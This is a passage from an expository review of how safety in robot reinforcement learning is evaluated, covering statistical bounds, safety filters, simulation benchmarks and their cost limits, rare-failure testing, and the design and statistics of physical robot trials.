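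The deduction is large when the sample is small. With $\delta = 0.01$, the value Hsu and colleagues use in their experiments, it is at least 57 percentage points for ten rooms, 19 for a hundred and 7 for a thousand, even if fine-tuning changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the formula and say that reasonably tight bounds require at least a few hundred rooms. They report lower bounds of 70–90% on performance and safety in unseen environments.

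A bound of 80% may be useful to a developer, but it is far from the categorical safety that Oh and colleagues want. It is an average over rooms, so a robot could satisfy it by succeeding in four rooms out of five and crashing every time in the fifth. It doesn't give the collision rate, because the remaining 20% can include runs that took too long. It also covers only short runs, since the simulations ended after at most 20 seconds.

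The theorem requires that the $N$ rooms and the robot's future rooms come from the same distribution. If none of the sampled rooms had a glass door and some future ones do, the average score contains no information about glass doors, and the problem would not show up in the formula. Hsu and colleagues state this assumption. But their $N$ rooms were simulated, with realistic layouts and furniture, so strictly, the bound applies only to simulated rooms of the same kind. Whether it extends to physical rooms depends on how faithful the simulation is.

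That step was tested on a four-legged robot, with three runs in each of ten real indoor spaces. These thirty runs could reveal a badly wrong bound, although runs in the same space are not independent.

This approach is attractive because the bound covers the whole system, including parts that nobody has proved correct. Hsu and colleagues' robot has a learned safety filter, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how close the robot will come to an obstacle. The filter trains on distances to obstacles, so it can learn from near misses as well as collisions. It reduced violations during fine-tuning by up to 77% compared with earlier methods. Any mistakes it makes in the sampled rooms lower the average score, and therefore the bound.

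Scenario-based bounds are calculated from sampled runs instead of sampled rooms. In the simplest case, if a fixed policy completes 1,000 independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate is at most about 0.46%, with 99% confidence. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use sampled runs to map two regions of states, one with a strict tolerance for violations and one with a looser one. They then generate new training situations from the gap between the regions, where the policy's safety is in doubt, and retrain the policy on them to tighten the bounds.

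Their theorem assumes that the runs sampled in training represent the runs in deployment, which they call "a trivial assumption". That may be true for the standard simulated tasks they tested the method on, but it is probably the assumption most likely to fail when a robot leaves the laboratory.

### How recent papers test their proofs

Oh and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning is safe from the first practice run if it uses a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones. They also prove that learning with this filter converges whenever the same algorithm would converge without one, and that the resulting policy performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. This answers a common complaint that filters hold learning back. The theorem assumes that the perfect filter exists, that every practice run starts in a safe state, and that the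 rules of the environment don't change.

Oh and colleagues ran their experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark, where a small car either drove to a goal among pillars or followed a circle inside a walled square. The car's sensors supplied 72 readings in one task and 40 in the other, far too many for exact reachability analysis, so the team had to approximate the perfect filter. They trained five policies per task with each of two filters. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still come safely to a stop, and the car had no violations in training with it. The other relied on a learned estimate of $V$ and allowed some violations, although fewer than occurred under two comparison methods without filters.

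Oh and colleagues also gave the learned filter an advantage by trying several intervention thresholds and keeping the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations. A developer working with a physical robot would have to fix the threshold before the first run and could get a worse result.

The zero count for the look-ahead filter agrees with the theorem, but the conditions were favourable. Both the filter's predictions and the car were simulated, so the experiment did not test how well the filter works under unmodelled drift. Stopping counted as safe because the walls and pillars never moved, but a robot arm that stops while holding a pan of hot oil over someone's lap is still dangerous.

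Other tests use even simpler worlds. Shields are similar to safety filters but are used for systems with a finite number of states. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its shield on problems with 81 to about 100,000 states, the largest being a version of Pacman. Wang and colleagues compare methods on two vehicle models, the simpler of which has five state variables. Such tests can show that the software does what the theorem describes, and they can compare the drawbacks of different methods, but they provide little evidence that the assumptions hold on a physical machine. For barrier functions, Ames and colleagues do describe hardware experiments with automotive safety systems and dynamic robots.

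### Perception, contact and harms nobody listed

A filter can act only on the state it receives, and a learned robot often has to estimate that state from camera images. If the camera system places the wall 5 cm too far away, the filter permits $-\alpha(x + 0.05)$ and the robot again ends up 5 cm past the limit. Raising $\alpha$ doesn't help this time. A robust filter can subtract a known error bound from the measured distance, but vision errors rarely have such a bound, because a detector can miss an obstacle entirely, such as a glass door.

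Conformal prediction replaces the missing bound with a statistical one. An engineer runs the vision system in, say, 99 sample rooms, records the largest error in each, and takes the 95th smallest as a safety margin. In another room from the same distribution, the largest error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that margin. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) also pursues statistical safety assurances for robots that navigate with learned perception. Hsu and colleagues point out that conformal guarantees hold only on average over the possible samples, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound holds with a chosen level of confidence for the sample actually drawn. An unlucky choice of 99 rooms could therefore produce a margin that is too small.

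Another objection is that nobody has an accurate model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) concede that shields typically require the safety-relevant dynamics to be known, a requirement "seldom met in practice". Their shield uses sets of possible transition probabilities, and every policy it allows is safe for the whole set. Existing methods can estimate these sets from samples, in which case the guarantee depends on the samples as well as the proof. Learned filters do not need explicit equations, but they lack the proof. Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation of their filter for computers too slow to run the exact version, but state that the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

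Contact is harder to handle. Kim and colleagues list weak formal support for long, contact-heavy tasks as one of the field's persistent gaps. An arm can't clear a table without touching anything, so its safe set has to limit force, which depends on the stiffness and friction of objects the robot may never have handled. The standard theorems also assume that motion changes smoothly with the robot's state, but contact forces can appear abruptly. Still, engineers have applied barrier functions to walking robots, whose feet strike the ground at every step.

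In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) assumed that differences between simulation and reality make some safety violations by a robot arm unavoidable, so they limited the expected damage instead. Their method keeps the probability of a violation multiplied by the motors' torque limit below a fixed value. A robot that breaks its safety rule half the time is allowed a tenth of the torque of one that breaks it 5% of the time. This seems sensible for bumps and squeezes, but the method assumes that the worst possible damage is proportional to torque. Held and colleagues did not test that assumption, and a robot holding a knife can do serious harm with very little torque.

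Some harms are difficult to describe as a set of forbidden states. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) calls a system safe with respect to a "user-defined" set, so the proof doesn't cover anything the user left out. A robot arm wiping a counter may have the same positions, speeds and forces whether its cloth is clean or has just touched raw chicken. Designers can add a variable that records what the cloth has touched. They can also label whole runs as safe or unsafe instead of single states, as Prashant and Easwaran do, but either method requires someone to think of the hazard first.

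*Human-AI Safety* proposes extending filters to the learned representations inside generative AI models, which may capture hazards that nobody has written down. In its hypothetical example, an AI assistant advising a person changes its wording to specify a microwave-safe bowl. For a robot, such a filter would have to learn from examples which situations are dangerous, and its developers would need to test how often it was wrong.

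## The case for large-scale testing in simulation

Anyone who doubts the assumptions behind a proof has to test them, but nobody wants to deliberately cause the failures that matter most. In a simulator, a researcher can send a robot into a glass door a thousand times without breaking anything, keeping the scene identical or changing one detail at a time. Tests are harder to repeat on physical robots. Lynnerup and colleagues found that supposedly identical runs diverged on their arm but not in the simulator.

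Simulation is also fast. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-jointed arm for 500 million time steps in 13 minutes. At 0.02 seconds per step, a physical arm would need about 116 days of continuous movement to get the same practice. They call fast simulation essential because researchers must retrain a robot from scratch many times to tune settings, try other tasks and find out how much of a result was luck. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* treats common benchmarks as a crucial step towards robots that learn safely.

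*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced the field's best-known benchmark, gave a further reason for testing in simulation. It predicted that simulators would prove too crude for problems such as interaction with people, so training would move into the real world and algorithms would have to be safe while they were still learning. An algorithm that keeps crashing in a simulator can be ruled out before it injures anyone.

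### How the benchmarks work

The Safety Gym benchmark has three simulated robots: a simple one that turns and drives, a small car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box, while avoiding danger zones marked on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. At every time step the simulator gives the robot a reward for progress and, separately, a cost of 1 if it is doing something unsafe and 0 if it isn't. The cost is therefore the same whether the robot brushes against a vase or rams it, and whether it breaks one rule or two at once.

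The designer decides what counts as unsafe. In the easier version of the goal task, for example, the robot can hit a vase in the scene without penalty.

Later benchmarks extend this basic design. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, speed limits, camera images, and a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball, where the safety rule limits how far certain finger joints may bend. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added drones and arms, and built eight algorithms on the same code so that researchers could compare them fairly. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) used the engine of the video game Doom. The robot's stand-in sees the world in first person, and a longer fall is scored as more unsafe than a short one. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one, a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, and in another a six-legged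 robot has to walk while keeping some of its feet off the ground. Most of these tasks involve moving around, while benchmarks such as MANIGUARD cover handling objects.

Safety Gym generates a new layout at the start of each episode (one simulated run), so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route. But Ray and colleagues did not reserve a separate set of layouts for testing, so the same generator produces the training and test layouts. HASARD also starts each episode from a random configuration, and the main comparison in CRAX tests each policy on the task and difficulty level it trained on. A good score therefore shows that a robot can cope with new arrangements of familiar hazards, but it provides little evidence about hazards the generator never produces.

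### What a limit of 25 permits

Ray and colleagues left the cost limit to the designer. A limit of 25 per episode has since become customary, and Ji and colleagues, Tetteh and Fleming, and the CRAX team all use it. If each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, this limit allows a robot to spend an average of 2.5% of its time doing something the designers ruled out.

The limit applies to the average, so robots that behave very differently can all satisfy it. The robots in this table are invented, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

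| What the robot does | Average cost | Episodes with a violation | Average longest unsafe stretch | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enters a danger zone | 0 | 0% | 0 steps | Yes |
| Cuts across five danger zones per episode, for four steps each | 20 | 100% | 4 steps | Yes |
| Stays in one danger zone for 20 steps per episode | 20 | 100% | 20 steps | Yes |
| Spends two episodes in every hundred entirely inside a danger zone | 20 | 2% | 20 steps | Yes |
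| Clips 26 danger zones per episode, for one step each | 26 | 100% | 1 step | No |

A robot can thus enter a danger zone in every episode and still count as safe. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that such scoring treats rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones. They propose measuring how many unsafe steps occur in a row, which would distinguish a robot that cuts across danger zones from one that stays in them. But their measure is also an expected value, so it would probably not distinguish a 20-step stay in every episode from a rare disaster.

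Ray and colleagues defend using a cost limit by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. That seems right for something like motor temperature. It is less clear why 25 steps of contact with a fragile vase would be such a point, and the number doesn't appear to depend on the task. In CRAX the limit is 25 whether an episode lasts 200 steps or 2,000. If each unsafe step adds one unit of cost, the two-jointed arm could be unsafe for 12.5% of a 200-step episode, and a walking robot for 1.25% of a 2,000-step one. Some CRAX tasks also use graded costs, which are lower at the edge of a danger zone than at its centre, so a total of 25 can represent far more than 25 unsafe steps.

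### Results from CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe RL algorithms with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. They trained each one on all eight tasks at all three levels, with ten independent runs per combination, each starting from a different random seed. They measured the final policies over 128 episodes and called a result safe if the average cost was below 25. The last column shows how often each algorithm had the highest reward among the safe results.

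| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Safe results out of 24 | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Raises a penalty weight while cost is over the limit (the Lagrangian method) | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Same, with smoother adjustment of the weight | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much of its allowance is left | 6 | 1 |
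| P3O | Increases a penalty when the policy breaks the limit | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts how far each update can change the policy | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

PPOLag stayed within the cost limit most reliably, but it often gave up a lot of reward to do so. On the hardest version of a task in which the robot pushes a block to a moving goal, PPO earned a reward of 49.5 with an average cost of 461. PPOLag reduced the cost to 24.9, but its reward fell to 5.8. FOCOPS also stayed within the limit, with a cost of 24.3, and earned 40.8, so meeting the limit did not require giving up most of the reward that PPOLag lost.

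On the hardest task for the six-legged robot, no algorithm that met the limit earned a reward above 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO. The robots satisfied the rule about their feet by making almost no progress. P3O's 0.1 was the highest safe reward on that task, so it is one of the eight in the table.

The dividing line at 25 also makes small differences look important. PPOPID failed on five tasks, but never by more than 1.5 units. On the easiest goal-driving task, PPOLag counted as safe with an average cost of 24.9 and FOCOPS as unsafe with 25.1, though the difference has no practical importance. Five of the algorithms had average costs between 24.8 and 25.2 there. They had learned to use almost the entire allowance. The training objective encourages this, because a shortcut through a danger zone saves time and has no penalty as long as the average stays under the limit. In one episode that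 Tomilin and colleagues plotted, a CRPO robot went around most of the danger zones and reached 31 goals, while a PPO robot drove straight through them and reached 33.

The final scores also leave out what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues examined this for four of the algorithms on the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average, but it also exceeded the limit most on nearly every task. On a task where a humanoid has to run without breaking a speed limit, its violations averaged more than twice the allowed level over training, although the finished policy stayed within that level. A developer who planned to train on a physical robot would care about the training figure at least as much as the final one.

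Three seeds are probably too few to rank algorithms on a single task. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds per algorithm on the easiest level and measured how the uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% on either side of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. The original Safety Gym results used three seeds per environment, as did some of Ji and colleagues' comparisons. Ray and colleagues averaged the Safety Gym results over 18 environments, which makes their overall result steadier.

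Settings unrelated to safety can also change how the algorithms rank. On the easiest block-pushing task, lowering a parameter that limits the size of PPO's updates raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS. Their costs hardly changed.

These policies received sensor readings that showed where the goals and hazards were, an advantage many robots lack. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the robots camera images instead, no algorithm learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the robots earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit. The same algorithms may therefore struggle on a household robot that relies on cameras.

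### A ranking of algorithms

An obvious objection is that these tests compare algorithms but don't certify any robot. A developer deploys one trained policy on one machine, not PPOLag in general, and an algorithm's ranking in simulated danger zones is very weak evidence of how often that machine will hit somebody.

The benchmarks' designers mostly present them as research tools, not as replicas of real applications. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019) as a way to measure progress and compare algorithms. Ray and colleagues write that its scenes are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but do not simulate them exactly. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer well to complex real-world applications, and they list transferring policies to physical robots as future work. The HASARD team says that its benchmark is not meant to reproduce the full complexity of real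 applications, and Tomilin and colleagues describe CRAX as a research and benchmarking platform.

Zhao and colleagues go further and write that GUARD's eight types of constraint comprehensively cover the safety requirements of real-world applications. This is hard to accept, because the constraints vary in how many obstacles there are, whether the robot can pass through or move them, and where they can go. That leaves out hazards such as a cloth contaminated by raw chicken or a peanut served to someone with an allergy. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark does not fully include constraints that matter when people and robots work together.

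Simulation still makes sense as a first test despite this objection. If an algorithm can't keep a simulated car out of a painted circle after 500 million steps, developers have a good reason not to try it next to a person. A bad score is more informative than a good one, although even a bad score is informative only if simulated behaviour matches physical behaviour to some extent.

### Searching for rare failures

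Testers can also use simulation to examine one particular system, provided that its failures show up in the runs. Suppose a robot arm hits someone in one run out of 10,000. In 1,000 randomly chosen runs, there is a 90% chance of seeing no collision at all. Testers can find failures in fewer runs by staging difficult situations, such as a simulated person reaching across the table at the worst moment. However, the failure rate in these adversarial tests is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

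Importance sampling corrects for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in normal use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. A failure in situation $x$ counts with the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, and a run without a failure counts as zero. If the robot fails in $k$ of $n$ test runs, in situations $x_1$ to $x_k$, the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{w(x_1) + w(x_2) + \dots + w(x_k)}{n} .$$

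Suppose people reach across the table in one of every 1,000 runs, and the arm hits them in a tenth of those cases. The testers stage a reach in half of their 1,000 test runs and see about 50 collisions. They give each collision a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, because reaches are 500 times as common in the test as in use. The estimated collision rate is then 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, which is correct. This estimate rests on about 50 observed collisions, whereas 1,000 ordinary runs would probably have produced none.

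The estimate is only as accurate as $p$. If people actually reach across the table in one run out of 100, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. The testers also have to include every kind of situation in which the arm could fail, because the sum leaves out any danger that never appears in the test.

Much of the research on finding rare failures comes from work on self-driving cars. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the traffic around the car under test to create dangerous situations more often. NADE, a related method by Feng and colleagues, uses importance sampling to estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic.

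In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) ran the published NADE code repeatedly on the same simulated car. Their figures imply a risk of roughly 1.7 crashes per ten million tests, each about 400 metres long. At that rate, the car would drive some 2.4 million kilometres between crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, so testers need a faster method. But pairs of runs with the same code often gave clearly different risk estimates, so two laboratories testing the same car could disagree about how dangerous it was.

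Weng and colleagues divided the range of possible answers into small intervals and reported the midpoint of the interval containing the estimate, so that two nearby estimates usually become the same number. They also adopted a new stopping rule based on how much the results vary. With these changes, only five of 100 pairs of runs disagreed, and the longest run needed about one-eightieth as many tests as the average run of the original method.

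Rounding does not make an estimate more accurate. Weng and colleagues point out that a test that always gives the same number is perfectly repeatable but useless. The reported reduction in testing also calls for caution. The stopping rule includes a margin that depends on the largest weighted score a single test could produce, which they set at 0.0001. Their formula squares this number, but the standard inequality it is based on, rescaled to the same range, does not. The margin is therefore ten thousand times smaller than it should be, and the formal guarantee looks weaker than they state. In practice, every estimate fell within the stated distance of a reference value from extensive simulated driving.

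Weng and colleagues also applied the approach to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning. They measured how closely the robot followed commands to turn and to walk forwards, backwards or sideways at up to 0.3 m/s. The researchers ran 300 simulated tests with randomly chosen commands and used the results to decide which commands to test more often, mainly those near the upper and lower limits. They then favoured the same commands in tests on the physical robot, where each trial is expensive. The tests measured accuracy rather than rare accidents, but the same method would work for falls.

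Feng and colleagues could base $p$ for cars on extensive records of how people drive. Weng and colleagues had no such data on the commands a humanoid receives in use, and they say a more representative distribution is an important subject for future research. A company estimating how often its table-clearing arm would hit someone would have the same problem, because it would first need to find out how often people reach across the table in real homes.

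## The case for repeated trials on physical robots

Tests on physical robots can reveal effects that nobody thought to model. In a simulator, someone has to decide how slippery the plates are and how the light falls, while a physical test uses real plates and real light. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm try to open a drawer 450 times over about 11 hours, using the same policy throughout. The success rate held steady for the first 350 attempts and then fell. They attribute the drop to overheating motors, which a simulator would reproduce only if a programmer had included heat in the model.

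Taken strictly, this reasoning means that only a sufficient number of controlled trials on a physical robot can support a claim about that robot. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) argue more mildly in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that simulators give valuable insights but real-world evaluation remains indispensable for reliable deployment. Much of the work on how to run such trials comes from the Toyota Research Institute, and nearly all of it is about determining which of two policies succeeds more often. The same methods can test safety, but only if the testers count events that are relevant to safety.

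### Rules for a fair test

Kress-Gazit and colleagues, in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, set out a protocol for physical tests. Its first rule is to write down what counts as success before the robot moves. They learned why this matters when three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table with the empty cup, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. A criterion that required the robot to put the cup down "without tipping it over" would have settled the question. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criterion and somebody else score the runs, because a second reader is more likely to notice gaps in it.

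The next rule is to start every policy from the same arrangements. Testers can do this by overlaying a photograph of the desired scene on the live camera image and moving the objects until the two match. In a shirt-folding test with five arrangements and five runs from each, one policy succeeded in 72% of its runs and the other in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had started from the easy arrangements more often, it would have looked far better than the other even if it were no more capable.

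Testers should also alternate the policies within a single session, so that all of them are tested under the same lighting. The person scoring should not know which policy is running, and should not be the person who recorded the demonstrations. Demonstrators know how to set up a scene so that the robot does well, and they may do it without meaning to.

Finally, the evaluator fills in a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot hit anything. The table shows part of the rubric for a task in which two arms flip a pancake and serve it on a plate.

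| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Collided with something | 0 of 18 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 23 |

Policy C was by far the worst at serving pancakes, but it never hit anything. Policy B succeeded much more often but had the only two collisions. A paper that reported only success rates would have left this out. Two collisions are still weak evidence that B is more dangerous than A, because if the two policies were equally likely to collide, B would have both collisions nearly a quarter of the time.

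In another example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot had to place an energy bar on a tray. They did not count collisions with other items as failures, so they could have recorded them only with a separate question. The two policies succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs, but they failed differently. Six of the first policy's seven failures came from missing the bar or dropping it, while the second picked it up every time but sometimes left it in the wrong place. If the robot had been handling glasses, the first policy would probably have broken more of them.

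Software can answer some rubric questions. For a robot that pushes a bowl across a table, Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote a rule that the gripper must be above a set height whenever its sensor registers contact, as a stand-in for not touching the table. A program then calculated from the recorded data whether each run followed or broke the rule, and by what margin. The margin is useful for safety because it shows near misses, which a count of violations leaves out.

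### Eight runs after a lab reorganisation

The matched arrangements also revealed an unexpected problem. After the lab was reorganised, the researchers retested one of the shirt-folding policies, with two runs from each of four earlier arrangements. The policy failed all eight runs, although it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from those arrangements.

Bad luck probably doesn't explain the eight failures after the reorganisation. If the reorganisation had made no difference, and the 13 successes had fallen at random among the 28 runs, all eight later runs would have failed only about once in 480 times. Two of the four arrangements were also easy ones, and the policy had succeeded in all ten earlier runs from them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suspect a distribution shift, since the policy had not changed.

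This example supports physical testing and also shows how quickly its results can become outdated. Eight runs were enough to detect a collapse because the earlier runs provided an exact comparison. But anyone who relied on the original 65% would have been wrong about the same robot doing the same task in the same lab. A physical safety record must therefore describe the room as well as the policy, and someone has to repeat at least part of the test when the room changes.

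### Larger blind comparisons

The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) applied these rules on a much larger scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Arkhangelskiy calls it the most rigorous evaluation of physical robots so far. The team trained large behaviour models, which learn many tasks from a large collection of demonstrations, and compared them with policies trained on a single task. For each task, policy and set of conditions, they ran 50 physical trials, compared with the 10 to 20 typical in the literature, and usually 200 simulated ones.

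The physical trials came in bundles, one for each arrangement of objects. An evaluator arranged the objects to match an image, then ran every policy once in random order without knowing which was which, resetting the scene after each run. Other staff later rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded runs. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases and with 6.25% of the rubric answers.

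Across all tasks combined, the fine-tuned large models did better than the single-task policies, but individual tasks were harder to judge. On five long physical tasks that were not in the models' initial training, such as coring and slicing an apple, 50 runs per policy were enough to distinguish the policies' success rates on only two. The TRI team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

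The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a robot is ready for use. The trials also tested only one trained copy of each policy, and training again on the same data could produce a copy that behaves differently. A company that updates its robot's software would need new trials for the new version.

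Arkhangelskiy's comparison of four policies came closer to measuring safety because it counted safety stops, the operator's only way to intervene. A scheduler picked a policy at random for each run, and the objects were wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. The main results give stop rates from 2.0% for ACT to 18.6% for SmolVLA, the slowest policy, but an appendix lists 0% and 12.2% for the same two. ACT has the lowest rate and SmolVLA the highest in both sets of figures, but it is unclear whether ACT had three safety stops or none.

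ACT also lost objects outside the work area more often than the other three policies, in 5.7% of its attempts to move one. It would seem the safest of the four if stops were the only measure. A warehouse that handles glass bottles might prefer a policy that stops a little more often but drops fewer objects.

The random order mattered. Arkhangelskiy varied which side of the table the camera and the destination bin were on. One policy, GR00T, completed 57.8% of its work when they were on the same side and 35.6% when they were on opposite sides, because the other bin then partly blocked the view. That gap is larger than the differences among the three best policies. If one policy had faced mostly the easier layout, the comparison would have been biased in its favor.

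*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives up identical scenes to get more variety. Its evaluators were recruited at seven institutions and all had the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran two anonymous policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, scored their progress from 0 to 100, and said which was better and why. The study made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, bringing the total to 4,284 runs. These runs provided a reference ranking.

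Rankings from the paired comparisons were closer to the reference ranking than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. The paired comparisons had some advantage, because the reference ranking used the same scenes and tasks. Still, about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and dozens of scenes probably represent the world better than one table does.

However, a ranking does not give a failure rate, and the best of seven policies may still break things often. Evaluators' preferences can even conflict with safety, because a bystander might prefer a slower arm than an evaluator would. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently.

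### Stopping a test early

Each physical trial takes time, so researchers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary statistical tests do not allow this, because they assume that researchers fix the number of trials in advance and look at the result once. If a researcher checks after every trial and stops at the first significant difference, each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Adding trials to an inconclusive test creates the same problem. Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulations that using a standard test this way raises the rate of false conclusions above its nominal limit.

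Their method, called STEP, spreads the permitted chance of error evenly across the trials. Suppose a researcher accepts a 5% chance of wrongly declaring one policy better and can run at most 50 trials of each. Each pair of trials then adds 0.1 percentage points, so the total chance of a false winner may not exceed 1% by the tenth pair or 5% by the fiftieth. Before testing begins, a computer works out which scores are lopsided enough at each point to justify stopping without exceeding that limit. The limit must hold whatever the policies' success rates are, because the researcher doesn't know them. If the score still isn't lopsided enough after 50 pairs, the test ends undecided.

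Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to physical trials they had already run, to see when it would have stopped the testing. The table shows the results at a 5% error limit.

| Comparison | Observed success rates | Trials run per policy or condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
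| Placing a carrot on a plate, with more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Placing a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |

The ranges reflect different maximum numbers of trials, from 50 to 500. When the difference was large, STEP would have saved more than half of the trials. For the two carrot comparisons, Snyder and colleagues estimate that researchers would need to plan for about 500 trials of each if the observed rates were the true ones. The paper's headline saving of up to 32% is relative to other methods that also allow early stopping. In a combined comparison on three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while the two other methods needed 554 and 578.

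STEP works for any outcome with two values, so testers could use it to compare collision rates. In one simulated task, two policies tried to stack cubes, with success rates of 0% and 3%, and STEP took 225 trials of each to tell them apart at a stricter error limit of 1%. The arithmetic would be the same for a robot that never collides and one that collides in 3% of its runs. Early stopping saves many trials when the events are common, but rare accidents still take hundreds of trials to compare.

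### What a run without failures shows

A company that wants to deploy a robot usually needs an upper limit on its failure rate, and the most favourable result it can get is a series of trials with no failures at all. Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If this is below 5% for some value of $p$, a clean record would have been a surprising result for such a robot, so testers can reject that value with 95% confidence. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

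$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$. The limits are slightly lower than those from the Wilson formula, which also allows for error in the other direction. The last column of the table assumes a robot that does 50 tasks a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | What that rate would mean in use |
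|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 13 failures a day |
| 20 | 13.9% | 7 failures a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | Almost 3 failures a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | One failure every two days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | One failure a week |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One failure every 200 days |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a fleet of 1,000 such robots could have up to five failures a day.

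The robot's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to be likely to pass. If the true rate is 1 in 30,000, the robot has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit, though the data still have some value. With one failure in 50 trials, the highest failure rate still possible is 9.1%.

Developers may be tempted to fix something after a failure and start counting again. This is sensible if the fix works, but if it makes no difference, each restart is another chance to pass by luck. A robot that fails in 5.8% of its trials has a 5% chance of completing a series of 50 without a failure. With five attempts, the chance of at least one clean series rises to about 23%. A reader who sees only the clean series can't tell how many came before it, so the report has to include the abandoned ones.

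### Trials that share a cause

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but physical trials often are not. With the overheating arm, for example, every attempt after about eight hours used the same hot motors. Arkhangelskiy measured another case, in which each run involved moving several objects. The times within a run had a correlation of about 0.7, partly because they shared a starting layout. Counting each object as a separate trial would exaggerate the evidence.

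A common correction for correlated trials divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. Suppose a robot completes 50 trials without a failure, in five sessions of ten. With a correlation of 0.2, the 50 trials count as about 18 independent ones, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate rises from 5.8% to roughly 15%. With a correlation of 1, they count as only five, and the limit is 45%.

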